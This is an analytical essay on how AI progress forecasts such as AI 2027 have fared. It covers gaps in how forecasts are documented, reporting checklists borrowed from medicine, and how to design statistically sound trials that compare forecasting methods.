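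The verbal predictions leave graders more room to be generous. Lifland and Kokotajlo graded several as "fairly accurate" or "broadly accurate", and admitted that a passage about how companies train chatbots was already true when they wrote it. Unlike Mullins's team, who checked other people's forecasts, they graded their own, although they published their spreadsheet. They did record clear misses. By August 2026, China had not merged its AI projects as the scenario described, and leading American companies lacked the security that OpenBrain had in the scenario.

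### Medians that moved both ways

The forecasters' dates moved later during 2025. When *AI 2027* came out, Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030, later than the December 2028 his model produced. By early 2026 he expected an automated coder, a slightly easier target, in early 2032. In April 2026 he moved that date up to mid-2030, and Kokotajlo moved his up by a similar amount. The AI Futures Project attributed the April change mainly to new METR measurements. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder needed from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

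That last change shows how loosely a model's output can be tied to data. METR's results are direct evidence of how fast the time horizon is growing, but they don't show how long it must get before companies could do without programmers. A forecaster who revises both estimates after one impressive release moves the predicted date twice.

The biggest revision came in November 2026. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, and on 5 November METR published their estimate that AI progress there was about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. They guessed that AI had caused roughly 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, converted these figures into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, which put the world five months ahead of *AI 2027* on that measure. All of them now expected a "superhuman AI researcher"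 in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. This is a harder target than the automated coder, since a company with such an AI would rather lose all its human researchers than lose the AI.

This outcome was very unlikely under their model. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, had put the probability of a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November below 4%. The outcome is strong evidence that something in the model was wrong, although a good model can also give a low probability to something that then happens. In August, Lifland had written that his old median of 2030 looked better than the model's 2028.

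Lifland and colleagues got a new date by keeping only the simulation runs that matched METR's estimate. In these runs, the median arrival of a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. The date moved later when they also required the runs to match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May. Filtering runs this way is standard practice when the model is sound, but this model had just failed a test for reasons the group couldn't establish, and only a small fraction of its runs matched. If AI progress in those runs is fast for the wrong reasons, they may be a poor guide to 2027.

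They checked the result against several simpler extrapolations, most of which gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. These extrapolations assume that recent growth continues, and some rely on Anthropic's own figures for how much AI helps its staff, so they don't independently confirm the result.

Outsiders can't inspect much of the evidence behind the revision. Anthropic redacted the most important parts of METR's report, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said AI was speeding up research, but it was hard to say exactly how much. thezvi, who had expected fast progress, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

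Citing OpenAI's data, Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the length of real research tasks OpenAI's systems completed with 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend would predict. He argues that benchmarks favour tasks with clear-cut answers, while real work is messier. METR's estimate for Anthropic also rests on scores from well-specified tests. The OpenAI data suggest that progress is behind the *AI 2027* scenario, while METR's estimate suggests it is ahead. Both findings could be right, since they concern different companies and different measures.

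### What a correct prediction supports

A result favours one model over another only if the two gave it different probabilities. Cotra's success in forecasting spending is evidence for her method of projecting spending, but it doesn't help determine whether training a transformative AI takes 10<sup>24</sup> operations or 10<sup>41</sup>. Similarly, the revenue figure in *AI 2027* supports its account of demand for AI, but someone who expects humans to keep doing AI research until 2050 could have made the same revenue forecast.

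It can take a long time to tell which of two competing curves is more accurate. On the superexponential curve, the time horizon doubles four times in the first 15.5 months. With a constant doubling time, it doubles about 3.4 times in that period, so the two forecasts differ by a factor of only 1.5. METR's uncertainty about the time horizon of a single model, such as Claude Opus 4.5, can be larger than that. Yet the two curves reach Lifland's ten-year threshold three years apart. Over a year of accurate predictions would therefore be compatible with either date.

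Modellers could allow earlier tests by stating in advance where their model differs from rival models. The November result was informative because the modellers had given probabilities for the speed-up itself, the component that most affects the date, so the model's failure was visible within three months.

Published code lets people check a model without waiting for events. titotal found the infinite curve and the unused RE-Bench fit by reading about 300 lines of the code, and the Reddit user needed to change only one number. *The practical value of flawed models*, by another blogger, describes setting the chance of superexponential growth to about zero. If Lifland and Jurkovic had announced only a date, none of these people could have found the faults, and the forecast might have looked more solid than it was. Sarma and colleagues want independent researchers to routinely test influential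 models this way.

But the code covered only part of the forecast. The April 2025 write-up also included an "all things considered" estimate, which adjusted the simulation's output for politics and the economy. titotal left it out of the critique because the forecasters had not explained any further how they made it.

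## What published AI forecasts leave undocumented

The *AI 2027* forecasters did not fully explain their "all things considered" estimate, so if it proves accurate, nobody will know which method to credit. Many other AI forecasts have similar gaps. This suggests an argument that it is too early to ask which method is the most reliable:

1. To credit a method with accuracy, one must know what the method was, what the forecaster predicted, how likely they thought it was and how well a simple baseline would have done.
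2. Most published AI forecasts leave out at least one of these.
3. So nobody can sort the record of AI forecasts by method.

Some omissions do more damage than others. Anyone who knows a forecast's target and date can often work out a missing baseline later by extending the trend in the data available on that date. A missing probability does more damage, because if a forecaster names only a year, a scorer can measure how far off it was but can't tell whether the forecaster was overconfident. If the target is vague, the scorer has to interpret it, as Mullins's analysts often did. A missing procedure usually can't be recovered, because forecasters may forget how they chose a number or, once they know the outcome, remember a tidier version.

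### Obstacles to learning from old forecasts

Support for the second step comes from Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, who searched for lessons in past forecasts with lead times of ten years or more. He found it difficult to learn much from them and gives seven reasons:

1. Forecasters often state their predictions too imprecisely for anyone to judge.
2. Even when a forecast is precise, the information needed to check it may be hard to find.
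3. Forecasters rarely put a number on their confidence.
4. There is usually no baseline for comparison.
5. Forecasters' incentives to be accurate are weak or unclear.
6. Very few studies can show what made some forecasts more accurate than others.
7. Past forecasts may differ too much from the ones people want to make now.

One of his examples of imprecision is a 1964 forecast that a central data storage facility "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. As the internet grew, this came true in different decades depending on whether "wide access" means thousands, millions or billions of users.

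Even precise forecasts can be hard to check. A 1967 forecast put the US population aged 14 and older at about 232 million by 2000. Analysts checking it found two sources for the true figure, but these disagreed substantially, and one counted only people aged 15 and older. Agencies may also stop collecting a statistic before the forecast comes due. The AI Digest survey lost its question about persuasion for a similar reason.

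A forecaster's success rate is hard to interpret when the forecasts don't include probabilities. Someone whose predictions come true half the time was well calibrated if they gave each one a 50% chance, but badly overconfident if they gave each one 90%. Words such as "likely" don't help much, because people use them for very different probabilities.

Better documentation would help with vague targets, missing probabilities and, to some extent, missing baselines. But it wouldn't give forecasters a reason to try harder, and a collection of old forecasts still wouldn't be an experiment. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody connected with the best-known long-range studies had gone back to check the results.

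His list also doesn't show that *most* AI forecasts have these faults. He wrote about long-range forecasts in general, and he based his list on a literature search and the study he commissioned from Mullins, not on a count. For AI, the closest thing to a count is Armstrong and Sotala's database. Most predictions in it gave no timeline for human-level AI, and of those that did, about two-thirds seem to have rested on someone's authority instead of stated reasons. That supports the second step for predictions up to about 2012, but forecasters have since started publishing much more.

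Even well-documented forecasts can take decades to check. In an earlier project, Philip Tetlock asked political experts for forecasts up to 25 years ahead. He gave them fixed answer options, so he knew how often a random guess would be right. When he published the results in 2005, only a few of the ten-year forecasts had come due, so his "long-term" results mostly covered three to five years.

### Unresolved forecasts and untested models

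Sarma and colleagues point out that no forecast of AGI has resolved. This is a separate problem that documentation can't solve, because AGI will arrive at most once. Even if every forecast were perfectly recorded, there would be no outcome to score them against before then and only one afterwards. Forecasters can get around this only by also predicting things that will happen sooner.

They also find too little independent checking of influential models. Most come from one team or one person, and outside researchers have made no systematic effort to reproduce the results, look for coding errors or try other assumptions. Competing groups do this routinely in fields such as climate modelling.

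This finding needs some caution because showing that nobody has done something takes a thorough search, and Sarma and colleagues describe their work as a broad synthesis, not a systematic review. They also had to correct invented citations and overconfident claims in drafts written by language models. The finding is consistent with the case of the *AI 2027* model, where a blogger and a Reddit user exposed the faults rather than an organised review.

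In some cases, the people behind a measurement had an undisclosed interest in it. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The mathematicians who contributed problems learned this only on the day OpenAI announced o3's score. The version of a model that Meta submitted to the site formerly called Chatbot Arena was specially tuned and differed substantially from the one it released. Data like these can mislead even a forecaster who documents every step of an extrapolation.

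### Gaps in the measurements

Costa set out to forecast AI milestones but concluded that the public data could not support the analysis he had planned. His preprint covers evidence up to 12 August 2026 and examines 62 selected AI systems. He divides them into closed systems and open-weight systems, which anyone can download.

| Type of system | Number | Training compute known | METR time horizon measured | Both |
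|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | 27 | 8 | 26 | 7 |
| Open-weight | 35 | 35 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 62 | 43 | 26 | 7 |

Only seven of these systems can be used to test whether training compute predicts time horizons, and none of them is open-weight. This is because companies keep their compute secret and METR's measurements in this sample cover only closed systems, not because of anything forecasters did. The seven also aren't representative of the rest, because disclosure varies by company and year. None of the closed systems from 2026 has a compute figure.

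The evidence also comes from few places. Costa counts 71 quantitative results and finds that 52 of them, or 73.2%, come from METR's programme. If *s*<sub>i</sub> is the share of results from source *i*, the number of equally large sources that would give the same concentration is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i s_i^2} = \frac{1}{0.542} \approx 1.85$$

At least 16 sources contributed, but the evidence is as concentrated as if fewer than two had.

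This is an unreviewed preprint by a single author, and METR's 73.2% share of the results partly reflects how he chose and counted the data. He picked many of the systems because they had the records he needed to analyze compute and capability. He also seems to have counted each METR system twice, since METR reports both a 50% and an 80% time horizon for each of its 26 systems, which makes exactly 52 results. Counting each system once would give METR 26 of 45 results, or 58%.

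Even the lower share would be a concern for anyone comparing methods, because the AI Futures Project's models, simple extrapolations and some of the questions put to expert panels all use METR's time horizons. If METR's tasks turn out to be unlike real work, forecasts from all three methods could be wrong in the same direction, and their agreement would have been little evidence of their accuracy.

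### Where the complaint holds

Many organisations now publish a good deal about their forecasts. Murphy and colleagues, for example, include appendices with the survey questions, the method for combining answers and the results for each question. AI Impacts publishes its definitions and explains how it assigns people to questions. The *AI 2027* forecasters published their code. The table is a rough judgement based on the forecasts already described.

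| Kind of forecast | Usually documented | Often missing |
|---|---|---|
| Expert survey | Questions, selection of people, response rate, aggregation | How each person reached an answer |
| Tournament or panel | Questions, dates, resolution rules, scores | How each person reached an answer, apart from some written explanations |
| Forecasting platform | Resolution rules, history of the group forecast | Who answered and how they reasoned |
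| Trend extrapolation | Data and fitted curve | Curves that the forecaster tried and dropped |
| Explicit model | Equations, sometimes code | Reasons for adjustments made by judgement |
| Public statement | Author and date | Probability, resolution rule and procedure |

The complaint about undocumented methods is weakest where organisers control the procedure, because researchers can then sort the forecasts by method. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute knew exactly how it had produced both the median forecast of all participants and the forecast from a formula that extended the trend, so it could compare the two.

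The claim that published AI forecasts leave their methods undocumented is much stronger for respondents' reasoning than for survey procedure. A survey's organisers can document every step from the invitation to the published median without learning whether any respondent extended a trend or thought of a similar case.

Public statements are the most poorly documented AI forecasts. But researchers who compare only well-documented forecasts will learn mainly about people who expected someone to check their work, and little about the predictions of company leaders, which may have more influence on governments.

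### Reporting standards from medicine

Medical researchers have faced similar problems and drawn up checklists of what a publication should contain. *Recommended reporting items for epidemic forecasting and prediction research* (Pollett, Johansson and colleagues, 2021) presents a 19-item checklist called EPIFORGE. A review had found that forecasts of the Zika epidemic varied in how reproducible they were and how they handled uncertainty. A Delphi panel of 46 people then rated the draft items over three rounds, and a final meeting settled the disputed ones.

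Under EPIFORGE, forecasters should define their targets, describe their data and model, and share both or explain why they can't. They should state how far ahead they are forecasting, compare the results with a simple model where possible, and say whether they made the forecast before or after the outcome. If they publish the forecast as data, a time-stamped version lets readers confirm when it was made.

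Pollett and colleagues also distinguish forecasts of what will happen from projections of what would happen under stated conditions. The AI Futures Project's dates are closer to projections, because they assume that no government slows AI development. If a government does slow it, a scorer should set those dates aside instead of counting them as wrong, but wouldn't know to do so without a record of the condition.

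EPIFORGE is designed for models, so it includes little about how people were chosen and questioned. Gattrell, Logullo and colleagues (2024) fill much of this gap in *ACCORD (ACcurate COnsensus Reporting Document)*, a 35-item checklist for health studies in which a group tries to reach agreement, such as Delphi studies. Researchers who follow it report how they chose and invited the panel, what incentives they offered, how they presented each question and how they processed the answers. They also report any items they changed or removed during the study, conflicts of interest and the role of the funder.

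ACCORD has no item for how a forecast turned out, because consensus panels usually vote on recommendations, which don't later prove true or false. Gattrell and colleagues say they don't intend it for use outside health, but a companion paper, *ACcurate COnsensus Reporting Document (ACCORD) explanation and elaboration*, suggests that ACCORD may help researchers in related fields, such as the social sciences.

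Both checklists cover only reporting. A forecaster who picked a date at random and said so could honestly complete much of either checklist. That would still be useful, because a scorer could then classify the forecast by its method.

Enforcing such a standard would be harder for AI forecasts than for medical papers. Many medical journals require authors to submit a checklist, and Pollett and colleagues cite evidence that this has improved reporting. Most AI forecasts appear on blogs, forums and forecasting platforms, where no journal editor can require one. Funders and the platforms could require a checklist instead.

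### A minimum record for AI forecasts

Most of the fields in a record for AI forecasts can come from the two checklists. The ten fields below would let someone who wasn't involved in a forecast score it and classify it by method.

| Field | What to write down | Nearest existing standard |
|---|---|---|
| Target and resolution rule | The event or quantity, who or what will settle it, and what happens if the source disappears | EPIFORGE, for the target |
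| Date | When the forecaster made the forecast, and the latest information used | EPIFORGE and ACCORD, in part |
| Probabilities | A chance for each outcome or date, or a range with its stated probability | EPIFORGE |
| Procedure | The steps from information to forecast, including adjustments by judgement | Both |
| Inputs | Data, assumptions and background material, with versions | Both |
| Forecasters and selection | Who took part, who declined and how the organisers chose them | ACCORD |
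| Aggregation | The rule for combining answers | ACCORD |
| Discarded variants | Other models, questions or curves tried, and why they were dropped | Both, in part |
| Revisions | Each change, with its date and reason | Both, in part |
| Interests | Funding, employment and any stake in the outcome | ACCORD |

The first field is the hardest to fill in for AGI. Muehlhauser mentions naming a person to judge the outcome when nobody can define the target exactly. The tournament question on whether Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists works this way. His judgment gives a clear answer, but forecasters have to predict his opinion as well as the progress of AI. Paying a judge to assess the evidence years later can also be expensive.

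For forecasts about benchmarks, the resolution rule should name the version of the test, because after a revision like METR's, a forecast could be right under the old values and wrong under the new ones. Costa proposes a six-item record that includes the version, the tools available to the AI system and its computing budget. Converting between versions is also difficult. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% change of scale between the two versions of METR's test would take about 31 systems measured on both, and he had seven.

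Forecasters are probably least likely to volunteer their discarded variants, but these can change how impressive a result looks. Suppose a worthless curve has a 10% chance of passing a back-test by luck. If a forecaster tries *k* independent curves, the chance that at least one passes is

$$1-(1-0.1)^k$$

If each of ten independent curves has a 10% chance of succeeding by luck, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 65%. Curves fitted to the same data are seldom independent, so the true figure would be lower, but a reader who sees only the successful curve would assume 10%.

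The record has no field for a baseline because the people running a comparison can apply the same one to every forecast, as long as each record includes the date, the target and the data. This also prevents forecasters from choosing a baseline that is easy to beat.

### Two forecasts entered in the record

The records of AI forecasts can differ greatly, as a panel question and a company statement show. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) asked its panel for the probability that, by certain dates, AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a set of famous unsolved problems in mathematics.

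The company statement comes from the recommendations for a national AI plan that Anthropic (2025) sent the White House in March 2025. Anthropic wrote in the document that powerful AI systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". In a web post about the recommendations, it wrote, "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027".

| Field | Forecasting Research Institute's question | Anthropic's statement |
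|---|---|---|
| Target and resolution rule | AI solves, or substantially helps to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by a stated date | "Powerful AI", defined by a list of abilities |
| Date | 18 August to 15 September 2025 | March 2025 |
| Probabilities | For 2040, a quarter of experts gave 81% and another quarter 30% | "Expect" in the post, "could" in the submission |
| Procedure | Each respondent's own | Based on "current research trajectories" |
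| Inputs | The question and whatever respondents knew or looked up | No particular data cited in either sentence |
| Forecasters and selection | 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public | Anthropic, referring to an essay by its chief executive |
| Aggregation | By group, with a published method for combining distributions | Unclear whose views "we" combines |
| Discarded variants | To add: any draft questions that the institute dropped | To add: any other dates that Anthropic considered |
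| Revisions | To add: dated changes to the question or the report | To add: which of the two wordings takes priority |
| Interests | To add: funders, and panellists' stakes in AI companies | Develops the systems in question and was advising on policy |

Sarma and colleagues report the probabilities for 2040, which are presumably the upper and lower quartiles of the experts' answers. A scorer can use them to judge the panel's forecast. If AI has solved such a problem by 2040, an expert who said 81% will have a Brier score of 0.04, and one who said 30% will have a score of 0.49. But the scorer couldn't tell which approach worked without knowing how the two experts reasoned. Written explanations could help. The Forecasting Research Institute says it has published an analysis of such explanations for a later survey, along with the question details.

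People may also disagree about whether an AI system "substantially assisted" with a proof, for example if a mathematician completed it from an idea the system suggested. They may disagree about when the event happened too, since mathematicians can take years to accept a long proof. OpenAI's unconfirmed claim about the Navier–Stokes equations suggests that these details could matter well before 2040. The institute could settle them in advance by naming judges and stating whether the date of the proof or of its acceptance counts.

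The revisions field matters for the LEAP panel because the Forecasting Research Institute has already had to reword its report on the confusing question about scenarios for AI progress. The institute made the same correction to its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*. The earlier wording said that the average expert gave rapid progress by 2030 a 23% chance. Anyone who copied it would score the experts on a probability that the institute had not asked for.

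Anthropic's statement is harder to score because its two versions are different forecasts. In the post, Anthropic predicts that powerful AI will arrive by early 2027. In the submission, it gives a date before which it doesn't expect powerful AI, and the word "could" allows for a much later arrival. If powerful AI arrives in September 2027, the post will be wrong, but the submission will look right. If it arrives in 2032, the post will be wrong by five years, and the submission still won't be clearly wrong.

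A scorer would also have to invent the probability. Suppose one scorer reads the post's "expect" as 80% and another reads the submission's "could" as 20%. If powerful AI doesn't arrive in time, the first scorer will give Anthropic a poor Brier score of 0.64 and the second an excellent 0.04. If it does arrive in time, the scores will be reversed.

Even if a forecast included a probability, people could disagree about whether powerful AI had arrived. Anthropic's list of abilities includes using every interface available to a person doing digital work, which a scorer could test with a set of computer tasks. It also includes matching or exceeding Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, which has no agreed test. A system might outperform prize-winning mathematicians while falling short in biology.

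Anthropic's forecast could be right despite the company's interest in the outcome, and Anthropic knows things about its models that outsiders don't. But it can also influence the outcome. Sarma and colleagues point out that forecasts can shape what they predict, as when chipmakers adopted Moore's law as a target. A company that tells a government and its own staff to expect powerful AI by 2027 may work harder to build it by then. If it succeeds, that would be only weak evidence that its forecasting method would work on events it doesn't control.

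The period covered by Anthropic's March 2025 forecast is only now beginning, in October 2026, so the company could still publish a probability and a test before the outcome is known. It would have to publish them as a new forecast with a new date, because it has now seen 19 more months of AI progress.

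## How to run a fair comparison of methods

Better records would let researchers sort AI forecasts by method, but the forecasts would still come from different people answering different questions. To find out how the method itself affects accuracy, researchers have to run a trial. People who work on AI forecasting were already asking for such trials in 2020.

### What AI forecasters asked for in 2020

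Gruetzemacher and colleagues invited 32 people with experience in economics, technology forecasting or AI forecasting to take part in a Delphi study. Fifteen suggested what the field should study and how, and 12 of them then rated the combined suggestions from 1 to 5 for importance and feasibility. The question of how best to validate forecasts of AI progress received the highest importance rating, 4.62. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also describe it as the most feasible, but its feasibility rating was 3.84, and several other questions were rated higher.

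The participants rated methods too:

| Method | Importance | Feasibility | People who rated importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrids of statistics and judgement | 4.52 | 3.78 | 6 |
| Extrapolation | 4.07 | 4.40 | 6 |
| Delphi | 3.69 | 4.29 | 7 |
| Expert elicitation | 3.38 | 3.75 | 5 |
| Prediction markets | 3.18 | 3.71 | 8 |
| Forecasting tournaments | 2.99 | 3.93 | 8 |

There were so few raters that replacing one or two of them could have changed much of this ranking. The ratings also reflect what the participants wanted the field to work on, not how accurate the methods are. Tournaments ranked last, but they have since produced some of the best data on the accuracy of AI forecasts.

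To validate forecasting methods, Gruetzemacher and colleagues recommended following people with good records on questions five to ten years ahead, and comparing methods on AI questions with shorter lead times. They also suggested reanalysing the data from Mullins's 2012 report with AI separated from the rest of computing. In addition, they proposed an inexpensive Delphi study in which PhD students in AI would answer questions already open on Metaculus. The students and the Metaculus forecasters would answer the same questions, but a difference in accuracy could come from either the participants or the method.

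### The design

A trial that avoids this problem has seven steps:

1. Fix the questions, with their resolution rules and dates, before anyone knows the outcomes.
2. Write each method as a protocol that a stranger could follow.
3. Assign forecasters to protocols at random, and give everyone the same information and time.
4. Apply simple baselines, such as no change and a continued trend, to the same questions.
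5. Freeze the forecasts in a time-stamped archive that nobody can edit.
6. Score them with a rule that rewards honest probabilities, such as the Brier score.
7. Analyse the difference between the methods on each question.

The choice of questions can decide the result. Trend extrapolation is better suited to questions about benchmark scores than to questions about new laws, where it has little to extrapolate. In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) suggest letting each side of a dispute nominate questions that are fair but hard for the other. Supporters of trend extrapolation and supporters of expert judgement could each submit a few hundred AI questions, and the organisers would draw from these at random.

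A protocol for trend extrapolation must specify which data to use, how many years of it, which curve to fit and when the forecaster may depart from the curve. A protocol for structured analogies must include the rule for turning ratings into a forecast. Even unaided judgement needs a protocol that sets the time spent on each question, because if its users spend two minutes and everyone else spends an hour, the trial will mostly measure effort.

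It is hard to give every method the same information. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI system forecasts better after breaking a question into smaller ones. The system researched the smaller questions two days after the main ones, so the more elaborate method also had newer information. Giving both methods the same archive of documents, with the same cutoff date, would have prevented this.

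Some people will drop out, probably more of them from the demanding protocols, as happened to Green and Armstrong. The organisers should count everyone under the method they were assigned and decide beforehand how to handle missing forecasts. In the competition described in *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024), a person who joined a question late received the median score of their own group for the days they missed. That keeps late starters from gaining an advantage, but it can't correct for the bias that arises when careful people are more likely to stay.

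### What each part of a score represents

A simple model splits a score into four parts. If forecaster *j* uses method *k* on question *i*, the score is

$$S_{ijk} = q_i + f_j + m_k + e_{ijk}$$

Here *q* is the difficulty of the question, *f* the forecaster's own tendency to score well or badly, *m* the effect of the method, and *e* everything else, including luck. Averaging over the people in each group and subtracting method B from method A on the same question gives

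$$d_i = (m_A - m_B) + (\bar f_A - \bar f_B) + (\bar e_{iA} - \bar e_{iB})$$

| Term | What it could distort | How the design removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Question | A method looks good because its questions were easy | Both methods answer the same questions, so the term cancels |
| Forecaster | A method looks good because better forecasters used it | Random assignment makes the groups alike on average |
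| Method | | This is what the trial measures |
| Error | A method looks good because events happened to suit it | Averaging over many separate questions shrinks it |

Organisers can remove the effect of differences between forecasters more thoroughly by having each person use method A on a random half of the questions and method B on the other half. But people carry habits from one method to the other. Someone who has just learned to fit trends will probably keep thinking about trends when told to use unaided judgement, so a method that involves training is better tested on separate groups.

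When forecasters choose their own questions, differences in question difficulty don't cancel out, so analysts have to estimate them. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) notes that people can improve a raw Brier score by picking easy questions, and adjusts for this by comparing each score with the average on the same question. Karvetski and colleagues instead subtract the score of the crowd's median forecast. According to *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), ForecastBench estimated each question's difficulty from the scores of all the methods that answered it.

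Adjusting scores to compare forecasters who answered different questions is weaker than giving them all the same questions. The superforecasters' scores on ForecastBench come from 2024, and AI systems now answer entirely different questions. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the comparison because it sells superforecasters' work, but it correctly objects that each layer of adjustment adds uncertainty.

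The model also assumes that a method helps equally on every question. If trend extrapolation improves forecasts of benchmarks but worsens forecasts of regulation, its average effect could be zero, which would hide both effects. Organisers can sort the questions into types in advance and report the results for each type separately, but then each type needs enough questions of its own.

### How many questions it takes

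Suppose the organisers want to detect an average difference of 0.03 in Brier score. They need to know how much the difference varies from question to question, which its standard deviation measures. Take this to be 0.15. They also want an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists (the test's power), and at most a 5% chance of a false alarm if it doesn't. These choices give the numbers 0.84 and 1.96 in the formula for the number of independent questions:

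$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2} = \frac{7.84 \times 0.15^2}{0.03^2} = 196$$

The assumed standard deviation of 0.15 is realistic. Bosse and colleagues compared their two methods on 500 questions and found Brier scores of 0.141 and 0.132, with the elaborate method ahead in 94.4% of random resamples of the data. These figures imply a standard deviation of about 0.13 for the per-question difference in scores. Their result, which they call significant, falls slightly short of the usual two-sided 5% standard. To detect a difference that small with 80% power, they would have needed about 1,600 questions.

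AI questions are seldom independent, because one strong new model can settle ten benchmark questions at once. If questions come in clusters of size *c*, and the differences within a cluster have a correlation of *ρ*, the number needed rises by a factor called the design effect:

$$1 + (c-1)\rho = 1 + 9 \times 0.3 = 3.7$$

With clusters of ten and a correlation of 0.3, the organisers need about 725 questions instead of 196. The table gives the numbers for other differences.

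| Difference in Brier score | Independent questions | Questions in clusters of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 71 | 261 |
| 0.03 | 196 | 725 |
| 0.02 | 441 | 1,632 |
| 0.01 | 1,764 | 6,527 |

Probability training in the Good Judgment Project had a benefit of roughly 0.02 on the scale used here, so the row for 0.02 shows about how many questions it would take to detect a benefit of that size. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 38 questions had resolved by 2025. By the same formula, a comparison with that many questions could reliably detect only differences of about 0.07 or more, even if all 38 were independent.

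Writing more questions about the same few models soon adds little information. However many questions a cluster contains, it provides no more information than 1/*ρ* independent questions, which is 3.3 here. The organisers therefore need at least 59 separate clusters. There may not be 59 unrelated developments in AI benchmarks in a year. Adding questions on company revenue, adoption, regulation and chip supply would help, as would running the trial for several years.

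Clustering can also let a reckless forecaster score well by luck. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, describe a forecaster who picks one winner of an election and bases every other political forecast on that guess. Half the time the guess is right, and the forecaster scores very well on dozens of questions. A method that led everyone using it to assume very fast AI progress could win a one-year trial by the same kind of luck.

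### Evidence on long lead times

A one-year trial can't directly test forecasts for 2045. The best evidence on long lead times comes from Tetlock's work on political experts, which began in the 1980s. In his 2005 book, which covered mostly short lead times, specialists struggled to beat people from other fields. When forecasting changes of leader, policy and economic indicators, they also had trouble beating base-rate extrapolation, a crude rule that assumes events will keep happening as often as before. Tetlock and colleagues complain that reviewers often exaggerated how badly the experts did, and say the study never showed that experts were no better than chance.

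In their 2024 article, Tetlock and colleagues revisited a small side project whose 25-year forecasts could by then be scored. Thirteen people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 estimated the chance that various countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast secessions and border changes. The researchers picked these subjects because they change slowly, which gave forecasters a reasonable chance of being right.

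| Subject | Specialists' average Brier score | Others' average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear proliferation | 0.034 | 0.057 |
| Borders and secession | 0.097 | 0.092 |

Specialists were clearly better on nuclear weapons, and their Brier score rose only from about 0.02 for five-year forecasts to 0.05 for 25-year ones. Over 25 years, 12% of the proliferation questions resolved as "yes". A forecast of 12% for every country would have scored about 0.10, though nobody could have known that rate in advance. Specialist knowledge made no significant difference to forecasts about borders.

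The evidence for long-range skill is weaker than the statistics suggest. Tetlock and colleagues compare the groups on 126 combinations of country, year and lead time, but all the "yes" outcomes come from India, Pakistan and North Korea, so anyone who predicted those three cases correctly did well on many of the combinations at once. Participants also spent about a minute on each country, and the scale forced them to choose between 0 and 10% for rare events. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* suggests that the high accuracy came partly from easy questions and partly from unusually gifted forecasters.

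So people can sometimes forecast 25 years ahead, at least in fields that change little and where the causes of change are well understood. AI changes a lot, and the causes are not well understood.

The article also proposes that each side in a trial state in advance how large an effect it expects, so that the losing side can't explain the result away. In the article's example, sceptics of long-range forecasting expect expertise to have no effect beyond five years, give or take 0.1 standard deviations, and optimists expect an effect of 0.2, give or take 0.15. The effect found for nuclear weapons was 0.4, which would be about 800 times as probable under the optimists' prediction as under the sceptics'. But these predictions were invented after the result was known, and in a real trial they would have to be made beforehand.

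### Substitutes for distant outcomes

Methods can instead be tested on short-range questions, on the assumption that their ranking holds for longer lead times. Tetlock and colleagues give this assumption some support, since accuracy fell more slowly as lead times grew on the subject where specialists were ahead from the start. But when they asked for the chance of nuclear war in the next ten years, proliferation specialists gave 5% and the others gave 13%, while for the next hundred years the two groups gave 40% and 42%. Knowing which group had the better short-range record therefore hardly changes the long-range forecast. Epoch AI found a similar result when it compared people who predicted early dates for HLMI with people who predicted late ones.

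Organisers can test the assumption gradually by using every protocol to forecast six months, one year, two years, five years and ten years ahead, and checking whether the ranking of methods changes as the lead time grows. Once the five-year questions resolve, they would have some basis for trusting or doubting the ten-year forecasts.

Intermediate milestones are more informative when they are steps toward the distant target and the methods disagree about them. If one method gives a milestone 70% and another 30%, their Brier scores will differ by 0.40 whether or not it happens. At 55% and 45%, the difference is only 0.10. But forecasters have to derive their forecasts of the milestone and the distant date from the same reasoning, or accuracy on the first won't be evidence of accuracy on the second.

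Consistency checks need no outcomes at all. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) lists them among the ways to evaluate AI forecasters without relying on resolved questions. A forecaster who gives AGI a 40% chance by 2040 can't give it 35% by 2045. A related check asks whether risks add up properly over time. If an event has a constant chance *p* in each period, its chance over *T* periods is

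$$1-(1-p)^T$$

so 10% over five years becomes 19% over ten and 41% over 25. The forecasts that Tetlock and colleagues collected differed from this formula by about eight percentage points on average.

If forecasts fail the AGI check, at least one of them must be wrong. Failing the formula is much weaker evidence of an error, because the yearly chance of AGI need not be constant. Passing either check doesn't show that forecasts are accurate, since someone who gives AGI almost no chance in any year will pass both. Consistency checks are therefore useful for rejecting methods that produce incoherent forecasts, but not for deciding which of the remaining methods is most accurate.

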